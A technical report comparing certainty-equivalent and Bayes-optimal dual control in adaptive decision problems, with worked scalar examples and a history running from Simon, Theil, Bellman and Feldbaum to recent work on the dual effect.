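# Planning under a prior versus estimating first: Bayes-adaptive control and certainty equivalence

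## The two procedures and why they can disagree

In an adaptive decision problem, someone acts repeatedly on a system without knowing exactly how it responds. For example, a doctor adjusting a patient's blood-pressure drug does not know how strongly the patient reacts to it, and finds out only from the readings that follow each dose. Control engineers, economists, statisticians and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from the results of one's own actions) have all worked on such problems, often separately, and two procedures recur in their work.

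One procedure is to estimate the unknown quantity from the data so far, act as if the estimate were exactly right, and repeat both steps when new data come in. This is usually called certainty equivalence. The other is to start from a probability distribution over the unknown quantity and choose the plan with the best expected result under that distribution, taking into account that today's action affects what the decision-maker will know tomorrow. Machine learning researchers call this Bayes-adaptive planning, and control engineers call it optimal dual control, a term that goes back to the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum in 1960.

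Planning under the distribution is, by construction, at least as good on average as estimating first, but it is infeasible for most realistic problems. *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) describes the optimal solution as computationally intractable. The practical question is therefore how much performance is lost by estimating first, and one small model is enough to show where the loss comes from.

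### A model with one unknown number

The model is

y = θu + e.

Here u is the action (the dose), y is the outcome (the fall in blood pressure), θ is the unknown parameter (the patient's sensitivity), and e is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) chose this model in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* because it has no dynamics to complicate the analysis, but the action still affects what the decision-maker learns.

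Before acting, the decision-maker holds a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what she knows about θ. Let it be normal with mean m and variance P. Once she has seen y, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which in this model is again normal, with new mean and variance

m′ = m + Pu(y − mu)/(1 + Pu²),

P′ = P/(1 + Pu²).

The estimate moves in proportion to the surprise, y − mu. The formula for the variance does not contain the outcome y, so the doctor knows before she acts exactly how uncertain she will be afterwards. She controls only u in that formula. If u = 0, the variance stays at P, because the reading is pure noise. Starting from P = 1, an action of 1 reduces the variance to 0.5 and an action of 2 reduces it to 0.2. The rule is simpler in terms of precision, the inverse of the variance: 1/P′ = 1/P + u². Doubling the action quadruples the precision it adds, and the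 sign of the action makes no difference.

She cannot know the new estimate, m′, in advance. Before the reading, m′ is normally distributed with mean m and variance P − P′, which is the amount by which she expects the reading to reduce her uncertainty.

A loss measures how bad an outcome is. Here it is (y − y∗)², the squared distance from a target y∗. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state of knowledge. The posterior depends on past doses and readings only through m and P, so the pair (m, P), called the belief state, can replace the full history.

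### Three policies

Under the certainty-equivalent policy, the decision-maker treats m as the true value of θ and takes the action that would then be best. Under the cautious policy, she takes the action with the lowest expected loss for the current period, averaged over the possible values of θ, and gives no weight to what she will learn. The Bayes-optimal policy minimizes the expected total loss over all periods under the prior.

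Richard Bellman's method of dynamic programming characterises the Bayes-optimal policy. Let Vₙ(m, P) be the lowest expected total loss that is attainable with n decisions left, and set V₀ = 0. Then

Vₙ(m, P) = min over u of { E[(θu + e − y∗)²] + E[Vₙ₋₁(m′, P′)] }.

The optimal action minimizes the sum of the loss expected now and the loss expected in all later periods, starting from the belief to which that action will lead. The later part is the cost-to-go, which the action affects through both P′ and the spread of m′. Deleting the cost-to-go from the equation gives the cautious policy. Also replacing the distribution of θ with its mean gives the certainty-equivalent policy.

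Computing the cost-to-go does not require knowing future observations. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, point out that a decision-maker can use the probabilities of those observations to work out what they will be worth to her. They call policies that do this "closed-loop" and policies that only react to past data "feedback". Under these definitions, the certainty-equivalent and cautious policies are both feedback policies.

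One solves the equation backwards from the last period, which becomes difficult almost immediately. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through a scalar problem with one unknown gain and find that the expectation already has no closed form with two decisions left, so they evaluate it by random sampling. The belief state in that problem is only two numbers, but in general it is a whole probability distribution. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, observes that merely storing a function of a distribution becomes a major difficulty.

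### A single decision

With one decision left there is nothing to learn for, and everything has an explicit solution. The miss, y − y∗, is a sum of three parts. The part mu − y∗ is the miss she would expect if the estimate were right. The part (θ − m)u comes from not knowing θ, and it grows with the size of the action. The rest is the noise e. Squaring and averaging gives an expected loss of

(mu − y∗)² + Pu² + 1.

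A decision-maker who treats m as exact overlooks Pu² and makes the leading term zero with u = y∗/m. Leaving aside the 1 that noise adds under every policy, her expected loss is Py∗²/m². If she keeps Pu² in the sum and sets the derivative to zero, she gets the cautious action

u = my∗/(m² + P),

with an expected loss of Py∗²/(m² + P). The certainty-equivalent loss is larger by a factor of 1 + P/m², and the cautious action is smaller by the same factor.

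When m = P = y∗ = 1, the certainty-equivalent action is 1, with an expected loss of 1, and the cautious action is 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.5. The cautious doctor deliberately undershoots. Her average outcome is half the target, which adds 0.25 to her expected loss, and the remaining spread in outcomes adds another 0.25. The certainty-equivalent doctor hits the target on average, so all of her expected loss comes from the spread.

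The gap depends only on the ratio P/m², the squared uncertainty relative to the estimate. This table fixes P = 1 and y∗ = 1 and varies the estimate. The losses again exclude the noise.

| Estimate m | Certainty-equivalent action | Its expected loss | Variance of θ afterwards | Cautious action | Its expected loss | Variance of θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
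| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The choice of policy hardly matters when the estimate is three standard deviations from zero. Doing nothing gives a loss of y∗² = 1, so the certainty-equivalent action is worse than doing nothing once P exceeds m², while the cautious action is never worse.

Certainty equivalence performs even worse when the decision-maker looks ahead to a second period. If she takes any nonzero action now and applies y∗/m′ next period, her expected loss in that period, as computed today, is infinite, because m′ is too likely to fall close to zero. Åström (2020), in *Adaptive Control*, writes beside a controller with an estimate b̂ in its denominator, "Very bad to divide by b̂!" Practical designs avoid this problem by limiting or penalizing the action. Klenske and Hennig add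 a penalty of U per unit of squared action. In the notation used here, the certainty-equivalent action becomes my∗/(m² + U) and the cautious one my∗/(m² + U + P). Parameter variance P therefore acts as an extra penalty on squared action, and adding it changes little if U is already large.

The same formula covers a simple system with memory. In Åström's lecture, the state follows yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + buₜ + eₜ₊₁, with b unknown, and the aim is to keep the state at zero. The action then has to cancel the current state, so the target is −yₜ, and his cautious control law is u = −b̂y/(b̂² + P).

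The cautious action is not always smaller than the certainty-equivalent one, though. If the coefficient a in the system yₜ₊₁ = −ayₜ + buₜ + eₜ₊₁ is also unknown, the one-step solution in Åström's 1975 survey is u = (âb̂ + p)y/(b̂² + P), where p is the covariance between the errors in the two estimates. With â = b̂ = P = 1 and p = 1.5, this gives an action of 1.25y, against the certainty-equivalent y. The larger action is safer here because the two errors tend to offset each other. The cautious policy is defined by averaging over the unknown parameters, which shrinks the action when the gain is the only unknown.

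### What a later decision adds

Averaging over the parameter can change the best action even when there is only one decision. Learning has value only if another decision follows. Different loss functions can show the two effects separately.

Suppose the observation is still y = θu + e but the loss is (u − θ)², so that the ideal action equals the parameter itself. Wang and colleagues use this as a benchmark. The expected loss is (u − m)² + P, which is lowest at u = m. The certainty-equivalent and cautious actions are therefore identical, and in a single decision there is no disagreement whatever. Now let there be two decisions. In the last period the best that anyone can do is to choose u = m′ and expect a loss of P′, so the expected total is

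(u − m)² + P + P/(1 + Pu²).

With m = P = 1, choosing u = 1 gives a total of 1.50, and choosing u = 1.2, which nearly minimizes the total, gives 1.45. The larger action adds 0.04 to today's part of the total and takes 0.09 off tomorrow's. Choosing an action other than the one that currently looks best, in order to learn, is called probing. Here the gap between the policies is only about 3 percent, and all of it comes from learning.

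Suppose the estimate in the steering problem is m = 0, so the doctor has no idea whether the drug raises or lowers the pressure. The certainty-equivalent action, y∗/m, is then undefined. The cautious action is 0, which yields no information, so the belief stays the same and the cautious action remains 0 in every later period. With a target of y∗ = 3 and two periods, the total loss is 9 + 9 = 18, ignoring noise.

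Suppose instead that she tries u = 1 with P = 1. Her first-period loss is 9 + 1 = 10. In the second period she acts cautiously on what she has learned, and her expected loss is y∗² × E[1/(1 + Pu²w²)] = 9 × 0.656 = 5.9, where w is a standard normal variable. The total is 15.9. The best first action is about 1.2, with a total of 15.8. Since the problem is symmetric, −1.2 is equally good, and inaction is a local maximum of the total loss between these two minima. Klenske and Hennig's sampled two-period loss also has minima on either side of zero.

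Probing does not always reduce the total loss. It adds Pu² to the loss in the first period and, because 1/(1 + x) is never below 1 − x, saves at most y∗²Pu² in the second. With two periods, a decision-maker who starts from m = 0 therefore gains by probing only if the target is larger than 1, the standard deviation of the noise. For any such target, some small probe reduces the total loss. A longer horizon lowers this threshold, because the saving recurs in every later period while the extra loss occurs only once. With nine periods after the first, any target above a third of the noise's standard deviation is enough.

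Every policy that involves acting produces some learning. In the bottom row of the table, the certainty-equivalent action performs very badly in its own period but leaves the decision-maker knowing θ almost exactly, while she learns little from the cautious action. She chose neither action for the sake of the information. Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, calls the learning that happens under cautious control "accidental". The more common term is passive learning, and deliberate learning is called active learning. The one-period ranking of the certainty-equivalent and cautious policies need not carry over to longer problems, because the cautious policy is by definition better in the current period but can yield less information for later ones.

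### Best on average, over the prior

By definition, a Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest expected loss when the expectation is taken over the prior. This does not guarantee that it is the best policy for the true value of θ.

The single decision with m = P = y∗ = 1 shows how much the two claims differ. The cautious action of 0.5 is also Bayes-optimal there, because no decision follows. If θ is in fact 1, the certainty-equivalent action hits the target exactly, while the cautious one has a loss of 0.25. The certainty-equivalent action has the lower loss whenever θ lies between 0 and 4/3, which has a probability of 47 percent under the prior. The cautious action has the lower loss on average because its advantage in the other cases is much larger. At θ = 3, for example, its loss is 0.25 and the certainty-equivalent action's is 4.

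Planning under a prior also carries no guarantee if the prior is wrong. If a decision-maker sets P = 0.01 when her real uncertainty is nearer 1, averaging over the prior gives a cautious action of 0.99, which is almost the same as the certainty-equivalent action.

One can also judge policies by their worst case instead of using a prior. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) does this for linear systems with a single input, where an imagined opponent picks both the disturbances and the model parameters. The optimal policy still trades exploration against immediate performance, and it becomes a certainty-equivalent controller once there are enough data. Probing can therefore be useful even without averaging over a prior, although the optimal amount depends on whether one averages or plans for the worst case.

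### Words that change meaning between fields

"Certainty equivalence" began as the name of a theorem. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a teaching text in computational economics, credits it to Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957). It applies to problems with linear dynamics and a quadratic objective, where one can optimise as if future disturbances were known, then substitute separately made forecasts without losing optimality. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, also use the term for a property that only some problems have. A control problem has it if the optimal policy keeps the form it would have without uncertainty, with the expected state in place of the true one. Klenske and Hennig, like many engineers, use the term for a procedure that can be applied to any problem, whether or not it is a good choice, and they call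 it the naïve option.

Derpich and Yüksel also report a definition under which a policy is certainty-equivalent if its action is the average of the actions that would be ideal in each possible case. In the steering problem, that action would be the average of y∗/θ, which does not exist when θ is normally distributed, although y∗/m is defined unless m is zero.

"Myopic" is also ambiguous. Klenske and Hennig use it for a controller that looks one step ahead and averages over the parameter, and Tesfatsion (1980), in *Global and Approximate Global Optimality of Myopic Economic Decisions*, uses it for maximising expected return one period at a time. Both are the cautious policy, which Åström's 1975 survey calls "one-step control". Wang and colleagues, however, equate their "one-step greedy" policy with certainty equivalence, which is correct only because they restrict themselves to losses for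 which the two coincide. "Dual control" now often includes approximations that only add some probing.

Amman and Kendrick (2006) proposed a classification in *A Classification System for Economic Stochastic Control Models* because economists were using several names for the same solution method. More recently, *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) argued that researchers in active inference, a theory of perception and action, rediscovered certainty equivalence after fifty years under different terminology.

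In this report, a "certainty-equivalent" policy is one that acts on an estimate as if it were true, whether or not that is optimal. A "cautious" policy is one that averages over the parameter for the current period only, whatever its author called it. "Bayes-optimal" refers only to the exact solution of the Bellman equation on beliefs. Simon and Theil identified a class of problems in which the certainty-equivalent policy is optimal.

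## When estimating first is exactly optimal, 1956 to 2026

Simon's theorem came from his work in the early 1950s on a Carnegie Institute of Technology team that planned production for a Pittsburgh Plate Glass paint factory. The company's managers had to set each month's output without knowing future sales. According to the historian Klein, the team lacked both the data and the computing power to work with the full probability distribution of demand. In 1954 Charles Holt and Simon conjectured that they would need only a forecast of average demand if costs were quadratic, and Simon proved this in 1956.

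The team chose quadratic costs mainly because they made the problem solvable, but also thought the shape was about right. Surplus stock costs money to store, and a shortage leads to back orders and extra machine set-ups. The team compared its rule with six years of the factory's actual decisions and calculated that the rule would have cut costs by 8.5 percent a year. Working out the constants took three hours with a desk calculator, and each monthly decision then took five minutes. The 8.5 percent figure compares the whole method with the managers' judgement, so it does not show how much the theorem contributed.

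### Why the mean is enough

A simplified version of the factory's problem has one decision. Let x be the stock of paint, u this month's production and d the unknown demand, with mean μ and variance σ². Next month's stock is x + u − d. The loss is the squared distance between that stock and a target x∗, plus a production cost of ru². For any random quantity, the average of the square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the expected loss is

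(x + u − μ − x∗)² + σ² + ru².

The variance of demand appears only as a constant, which no choice of u can change. The best production level is therefore

u = (x∗ + μ − x)/(1 + r).

With 100 cans in stock, a target of 150, average demand of 200 and r = 0.25, the factory should make 200 cans, however erratic demand is.

In the steering problem y = θu + e, the unknown multiplies the action, and the expected loss was

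(mu − y∗)² + Pu² + 1.

The argument fails at this line because the variance of the outcome, Pu² + 1, now depends on the action, so the planner can no longer drop the variance before minimizing.

Whether estimating first is optimal depends on how the unknown enters the equation, not on whether it is a lasting parameter or a passing disturbance. Suppose the doctor knows exactly how strongly the drug works but not the patient's untreated blood pressure, so that y = c + bu + e with b known and c unknown. The variance of the outcome is P + 1 at every dose. Each reading also gives her the same information about c at every dose, because she can subtract bu and is left with c + e. She therefore loses nothing by estimating c and acting on the estimate.

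The quadratic loss matters too. If a shortage cost the factory three times as much per can as a surplus, with both costs proportional to the number of cans and production free, the best stock would be the 75th percentile of demand. To find it, the factory would need to know the spread of demand as well as its mean.

The same argument applies to earlier months, because substituting the best u into the expected loss leaves r(x − μ − x∗)²/(1 + r) + σ², which is again a quadratic function of the stock plus a constant. QuantEcon solves an example with an infinite horizon, in which yₜ₊₁ = 0.9yₜ + uₜ + σεₜ₊₁, the loss per period is y² + u², and the discount factor is 0.95. The best action is about −0.52y at every noise level from σ = 0 to σ = 3, although noise adds about 28σ² to the expected total loss.

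Theil, in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957), confined the result to the first action of a plan. A planner who replaces all future unknowns with their means gets a full schedule of actions, but only the first is sure to be optimal, because later ones should respond to news that has not yet arrived. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he explained that the planner repeats the calculation a year later, when the second period has become the first. She never has to compare complete strategies that specify a response to every possible piece of news.

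In QuantEcon's version, the theorem also assumes that the planner's actions do not affect what she learns about nature's part of the system, which evolves by itself. A factory that records every order meets this assumption, because it sees the same demand however much paint it makes. If it recorded only completed sales, it would never learn how much more it could have sold in a month when it ran out. Producing more would then reveal more about demand, and a forecast of the mean would no longer be enough.

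### A state that the controller cannot see

Simon and Theil's planner knows the current state of her system and is uncertain only about the future. A ship's autopilot may not know even how far the ship is off course at the moment. Suppose the distance x changes according to

x′ = ax + bu + v,

and the autopilot receives only a noisy measurement z = x + w. The coefficients a and b are known, v and w are independent and normally distributed, and the cost is quadratic in the state and the action. Engineers call this linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, or LQG.

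By the separation theorem, one can solve this problem in two independent parts. The Kalman filter computes x̂, the mean of the state given all the data so far. The controller then applies u = −Kx̂, where K is the gain that would be optimal if x were known exactly. Wang and colleagues credit the result to Joseph and Tou (1961) and to Gunckel and Franklin (1963).

Derpich and Yüksel distinguish separation from certainty equivalence. Separation means that the optimal action depends on the data only through x̂. Certainty equivalence also requires that the rule for turning x̂ into an action be the same one that is optimal when the state is fully visible. They note that the separation result does not require normal noise, although without it the best estimate is no longer a linear function of the measurements.

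Not seeing the state does cost something. Let p be the weight on x² in the next period's cost-to-go and r the weight on u². Because the controller acts on x̂, its action differs from the ideal one by K(x − x̂), which adds

a²b²p²/(r + b²p) × Σ

to the expected cost, where Σ is the variance of x − x̂. The controller would like to reduce Σ, but no action can do so. If V and W are the variances of v and w, the filter first computes a predicted variance Σ⁻ = a²Σ + V and then, after the measurement, a new variance

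Σ′ = Σ⁻W/(Σ⁻ + W).

Neither formula contains u. The autopilot's estimate accounts for its own commands, so if it steers the ship ten metres to port, the estimate also moves ten metres to port and the error doesn't change.

We can also treat an unknown gain as a hidden state. In y = θu + e, θ is then a state that never changes, y is a measurement of it, and the updating formulas for m and P are exactly those of the Kalman filter. The problem still differs from the autopilot's in two ways. First, the coefficient on the hidden state in the measurement is u, so the controller sets the sensitivity of its own sensor and switches it off by choosing u = 0. This can make probing worthwhile. Second, the loss (θu − y∗)² contains the product θ²u², so it is not quadratic in the state and action together, which creates the reason for caution. The benchmark loss (u − θ)² removes this product but leaves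 the sensor unchanged, so probing was the only reason for the policies to differ there.

An unknown coefficient on the state is an intermediate case. In x′ = ax + u + v, with a unknown and x visible, the action u affects how much the controller learns about a only from the next period on, because it helps determine the next state, which will then multiply a.

Replacing the unknowns by their means can give different controls depending on how the system is written. Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, showed this with the system x′ = ax + bu, where a is random and nonnegative. Suppose a is equally likely to be 1 or 9. Its mean is 5, so in the last period the control that makes the expected state zero is −5x/b, which is also optimal for a cost of x′². If the same system is written with c² in place of a, then c is 1 or 3 and has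 mean 2. Squaring that mean gives 4, so the control becomes −4x/b. Van de Water and Willems avoided this ambiguity by finding the ideal action for each possible value of the unknowns and averaging those actions. They proved that discrete-time LQG problems are also certainty-equivalent under this definition.

*Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) generalises the LQG principle and bounds the loss from certainty-equivalent policies in a wider range of systems with hidden states.

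### The no-dual-effect condition

In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse looked for the general property behind the separation theorem. They kept linear dynamics with known coefficients and a quadratic cost, but allowed the measurement to be any function of the state and noise. An action has a dual effect if it affects the controller's later uncertainty as well as the state. Their condition rules out such an effect on the variance by requiring that, given the data, the covariance matrix of the estimation error (the equivalent of a variance for a state with several components) not depend on past actions. They concluded that the optimal policy is certainty-equivalent for every choice of cost weights if and only if this condition holds.

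The "if" part holds because not seeing the state adds a loss proportional to the error variance. If no action can change the variance, this loss is constant and the controller can ignore it.

A sensor whose accuracy depends on position violates the condition. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* gives an example in which the state starts with mean 0, the action adds to it, and its predicted variance is 2. If the sensor's noise variance is always 1, the error variance after the measurement is 0.67 whether the action is 0 or 2. If the noise variance is instead 1 + x², evaluated at the predicted mean, an action of 0 still leads to 0.67, but an action of 2 leads to 1.43. The dynamics are still linear, but the controller now has a reason to keep the state where the sensor is more accurate.

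Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof of the "only if" part. Bar-Shalom and Tse had reasoned that if an action affects later uncertainty, certainty equivalence can hold only if the certainty-equivalent action also minimizes the cost of that uncertainty. The certainty-equivalent action depends on r, the current cost of effort, while the cost of later uncertainty does not, so they concluded that the action could not minimize that cost for every r. But when the estimated state is zero, the certainty-equivalent action is zero whatever r is, so it can minimize that cost for every r.

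In Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample, the controller acts twice on a system xₖ₊₁ = Fxₖ + Guₖ + vₖ whose initial state has mean 0. It measures nothing before the first action and learns only the sign of the state before the second. The certainty-equivalent first action is 0 because the best estimate of the initial state is 0. Any other action would shift the next state to one side and make its sign easier to predict, so the controller would learn less from the reading. With F = G = 1 and all variances equal to 1, the error variance after the reading averages 0.73 if the first action is 0, 0.94 if it is 1, and 1.79 if it is 3. The first action therefore has a dual effect, but 0 is the best choice for both steering and learning. The certainty-equivalent second action is also optimal, since no later action could use anything learned from it.

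The counterexample depends on the initial mean being exactly zero. With any other mean and a positive cost of effort, the certainty-equivalent action would cancel only part of the expected deviation. A slightly larger action would bring the next state's mean closer to zero and make the sign more informative, at almost no extra cost, so certainty equivalence would fail. The counterexample disproves the equivalence that Bar-Shalom and Tse stated, but it is a narrow exception.

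Derpich and Yüksel's other result, a weaker version of the 1974 condition, is more useful in practice. The 1974 condition applies to every possible sequence of actions, including ones that no sensible controller would take. Derpich and Yüksel require only that the average error covariance be the same for all policies in some set that contains both the optimal and the certainty-equivalent policy. They prove that this still guarantees certainty equivalence when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. They describe a sensor that is perfect while the state is between −M and M and noisy outside that range. If the disturbances are bounded, the optimal controller for a fully visible state may always keep the state within the range. For example, M = 3 is wide enough if the initial state and the disturbances are between −1 and 1 and the controller halves the deviation at each step. The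 1974 condition still fails, because a large enough action would push the state out of range and make the sensor noisy.

### The heat-equation condition

Both conditions concern how an action affects uncertainty, whereas Wang and colleagues consider how it affects the expected cost-to-go. In the scalar model, the posterior variance P/(1 + Pu²) always depends on the action, so the 1974 condition fails at every belief. Certainty equivalence can still hold if the change in the belief does not affect the expected cost-to-go.

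The analysis considers a single step of the Bellman equation. The certainty-equivalent action must already minimize the current loss, as it does for (u − θ)². This requirement excludes the steering problem. The cost-to-go J(m, P) may be any sufficiently well-behaved function of the belief, even one that does not solve an actual control problem.

An action affects the expected cost-to-go only through the amount η by which it reduces the variance. After the reading, the variance is P − η, while the estimate has spread out around m with variance η. For a small η, the spread changes the expected cost-to-go by ½η ∂²J/∂m², and the lower variance changes it by −η ∂J/∂P. The two effects cancel if

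∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m².

This is the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out along a rod, with m as position and P as time. Wang and colleagues prove that if J satisfies the equation at every belief, the cancellation is exact for both large and small reductions in variance, and that no other J has this property everywhere. When J satisfies the equation everywhere, the certainty-equivalent action minimizes the sum of the current loss and the expected cost-to-go. Any reduction in variance lowers the expected cost-to-go if the left side is larger at every belief, and raises it if the right side is.

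The proof requires J to have continuous derivatives and to grow no faster than a power of m. The theorem does not cover a function such as max(P − γ, 0), which penalizes uncertainty only above a tolerance γ, because it has a kink at P = γ. Even so, this function gives a reason to learn only when P is above γ.

The solutions have a simple interpretation. Let φ(θ) be the cost-to-go when the parameter is known to be θ, that is, the limit of J(θ, P) as P goes to zero. If J also approaches this limit evenly enough, it satisfies the heat equation exactly when

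J(m, P) = E[φ(θ)],

with θ averaged over the current belief. Such a J cannot respond to learning on average, because today's average of φ(θ) always equals the expected value of tomorrow's. If φ(θ) = θ², for example, then J = m² + P. If φ(θ) = θ⁴, then J = m⁴ + 6m²P + 3P². These functions do increase with the variance P, but only by as much as is needed to offset the spread of the estimate.

Their main example is J = m² + λP with the loss (u − θ)². The expected square of the new estimate is m² + η, and the new variance is P − η. Adding the current loss gives a total of

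m² + 2P + (u − m)² + (λ − 1)P/(1 + Pu²).

The last term contains the action's entire effect through learning, and it is zero at λ = 1. This table shows the expected cost-to-go, excluding the current loss, for m = P = 1, where the certainty-equivalent action is 1.

| λ | Cost-to-go after u = 0 | After u = 1 | After u = 2 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
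| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 0.86 |

In the middle row, an action of 2 reduces the variance of θ from 1 to 0.2, but the expected cost-to-go remains 2. With λ = 2, uncertainty adds more to the expected cost-to-go than it would under the heat equation, so the decision-maker probes by acting more strongly. With λ = 0.5, she acts less strongly because learning raises her expected cost-to-go. Wang and colleagues searched a grid of 2,001 actions at each belief and found the same pattern for these three values of λ.

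The condition is sufficient for certainty equivalence in that step, but not necessary. At m = 0, P = 1 and λ = 2, an action of u adds u² to the current loss, and the information it provides lowers the expected cost-to-go by only u²/(1 + u²). The best action is therefore 0, which is also the certainty-equivalent action. Wang and colleagues give the example J = −P, under which any learning is harmful. Where the certainty-equivalent action is 0, it remains optimal because it produces no learning.

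The theorem also does not establish that a whole policy is certainty-equivalent. That would require the certainty-equivalent action to be optimal at every step, with the actual cost-to-go from the Bellman equation in place of an arbitrary J. Wang and colleagues leave that question open. The heat equation is a restrictive condition, and their own benchmark does not satisfy it. With the loss (u − θ)² and one decision left, the cost-to-go is J = P, so the left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is 0. More generally, an optimal cost-to-go can satisfy the equation only if uncertainty about θ adds nothing to the expected loss. In the benchmark, it adds to the expected loss as long as any decision remains.

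The case λ < 1 cannot arise from an optimal cost-to-go in this model either, because a decision-maker can always ignore what she has learned. It can arise if a designer uses an approximate cost-to-go, as most practical methods do. The controller will then avoid information that would have been useful.

For any well-behaved J, the difference J(m, P) − E[φ(θ)] contains the entire incentive to learn. In the example, this difference is (λ − 1)P. When J is an optimal cost-to-go, the difference is the amount the decision-maker would save on average if someone told her θ before her next decision.

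## Dual control and the value of information, 1957 to 1979

Statisticians call that saving the expected value of perfect information. The term dates from a period when researchers learned to weigh an experiment's benefit against its cost before running it. Bellman, whose *Dynamic Programming* appeared in 1957, supplied the general equation, and Feldbaum brought the problem into control engineering in 1960.

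### Beliefs as part of the state

In the late 1950s, engineers called many kinds of self-adjusting controller "adaptive". *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) cites a 1957 definition by Drenick and Shahbender, under which an adaptive system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. This definition gives no way to tell which adjustment is best.

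In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) treated adaptation as a decision problem with an optimal solution. They ranked problems by how much the planner knows. In a deterministic process, the planner knows what each decision will do. In a stochastic process, she knows only the probabilities of its effects, and in an adaptive process she doesn't know even those. For adaptive processes, they assumed that the planner has a prior and a rule for updating it, and that she treats the current distribution as the true one until more data arrive.

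The state then has two parts, the physical state and the current distribution, which Bellman and Kalaba called the "information pattern". Each decision changes both. Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the remaining decisions to be optimal from wherever the first one leads, applies unchanged to this larger state. But the cost-to-go becomes a function of a function, which Bellman and Kalaba said a computer could not handle for realistic models.

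They avoided this where a few numbers can describe every belief that might arise. In their example, the state changes according to x′ = ax + u + r, where a is known and the disturbance r is 1 with an unknown probability q and 0 otherwise. The cost is bx² after each step plus |x| at the end, and there is a limit on the size of u. After i ones and j zeros, Bayes' rule needs only those two counts. If the planner starts with a uniform prior, her expected value of q is

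q̂ = (i + 1)/(i + j + 2),

so three ones and a zero give 2/3. Writing z for ax + u, the Bellman equation with k decisions left is

Vₖ(x, i, j) = min over u of { q̂[b(z + 1)² + Vₖ₋₁(z + 1, i + 1, j)] + (1 − q̂)[bz² + Vₖ₋₁(z, i, j + 1)] }.

A computer can tabulate this, because the belief is now a pair of whole numbers.

Learning and control do not conflict in this example, though. The planner knows a, x and u, so she can calculate r from the next state whatever she did. Every action gives her the same information, as every dose did for the doctor who was uncertain only about the patient's untreated blood pressure. She therefore has no reason to probe, although the equation allows for it.

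In a second paper that year, *On adaptive control processes*, Bellman and Kalaba reported strong interest in adaptive controllers in the United States and the Soviet Union, but thought the theory and construction of these controllers were at an early stage. Feldbaum, in Moscow, published four papers on dual control over the next two years. *Dual control theory. I* (1960) introduced the idea and posed the problem of designing the best closed-loop system. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived the optimal algorithm, first for open-loop systems, which do not respond to measurements, and then for closed-loop ones. *Theory of dual control* (1961) applied the algorithm to stabilising a linear system and to searching for the minimum of a system whose output follows a parabola. *Dual control theory. IV* (1961) extended it to systems with memory and several inputs and outputs.

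A simplified version of the search problem shows why the controller needs to experiment. Suppose the output is y = (u − θ)² + e, the aim is to keep y low, and θ is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The mean of θ is 0, so the certainty-equivalent action is u = 0. The average output is 1 for either value of θ, so the readings never show which value is correct. With u = 0.5, the average output is 0.25 if θ = 1 and 2.25 if θ = −1. The expected loss for that period rises from 1 to 1.25, but if the noise is small, one reading is enough to locate the minimum and remove nearly all of the later loss.

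Feldbaum (1964), in *On a class of dual control learning systems*, described dual control as a combination of "trial actions of a cognitive nature" and actions that direct the system to the required state. In the parabola example, u = 0.5 partly serves both purposes but would not be the right setting for either alone, so the controller has to choose it based on the total loss.

### What an observation is worth

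The cost-to-go includes the benefit of information but doesn't separate it from other later effects. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer isolated this benefit for problems in which someone can run an experiment before making a decision. In their method, preposterior analysis, the decision-maker works out before the experiment what posterior she would hold after each possible result, what decision she would make and what payoff she would expect. She then averages those payoffs, weighting each by the probability of that result under her prior.

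Let V(p) be the highest expected payoff that any single decision can achieve under the belief p. The expected value of sample information is

EVSI = E[V(posterior)] − V(prior).

The expected value of perfect information, EVPI, is the same difference for an experiment that would reveal θ exactly. No experiment can be worth more than the EVPI, so one that costs more is never worth running. If it costs less, she still has to calculate the EVSI. Bar-Shalom and Tse observed in 1976 that a closed-loop controller performs this preposterior analysis at every step. In the steering problem with m = 0, P = 1 and y∗ = 3, for instance, a first action of 1 raises the expected loss in the first period by 1, and the information it provides lowers the expected loss in the second by 3.1.

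Information has no value if it cannot change a decision. The expected payoff of any fixed decision is an average weighted by the probabilities of the different values of θ, and before the experiment, the average of the possible posteriors equals the prior. If the same decision would be best after every result, its expected payoff averaged over the results is therefore the same as under the prior, and the EVSI is zero. If some results would lead to a different decision, she gains in those cases and loses nothing in the others. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare express this geometrically. Each decision's expected payoff is a straight line in the probabilities, and V follows the highest line at each point, so its curve can only bend upwards.

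This is also why an open-loop planner, who fixes her whole schedule at the start, has no reason to experiment. Bellman and Kalaba pointed out that choosing all decisions at once is as good as choosing them stage by stage when the process is deterministic, but only in special cases when it is stochastic.

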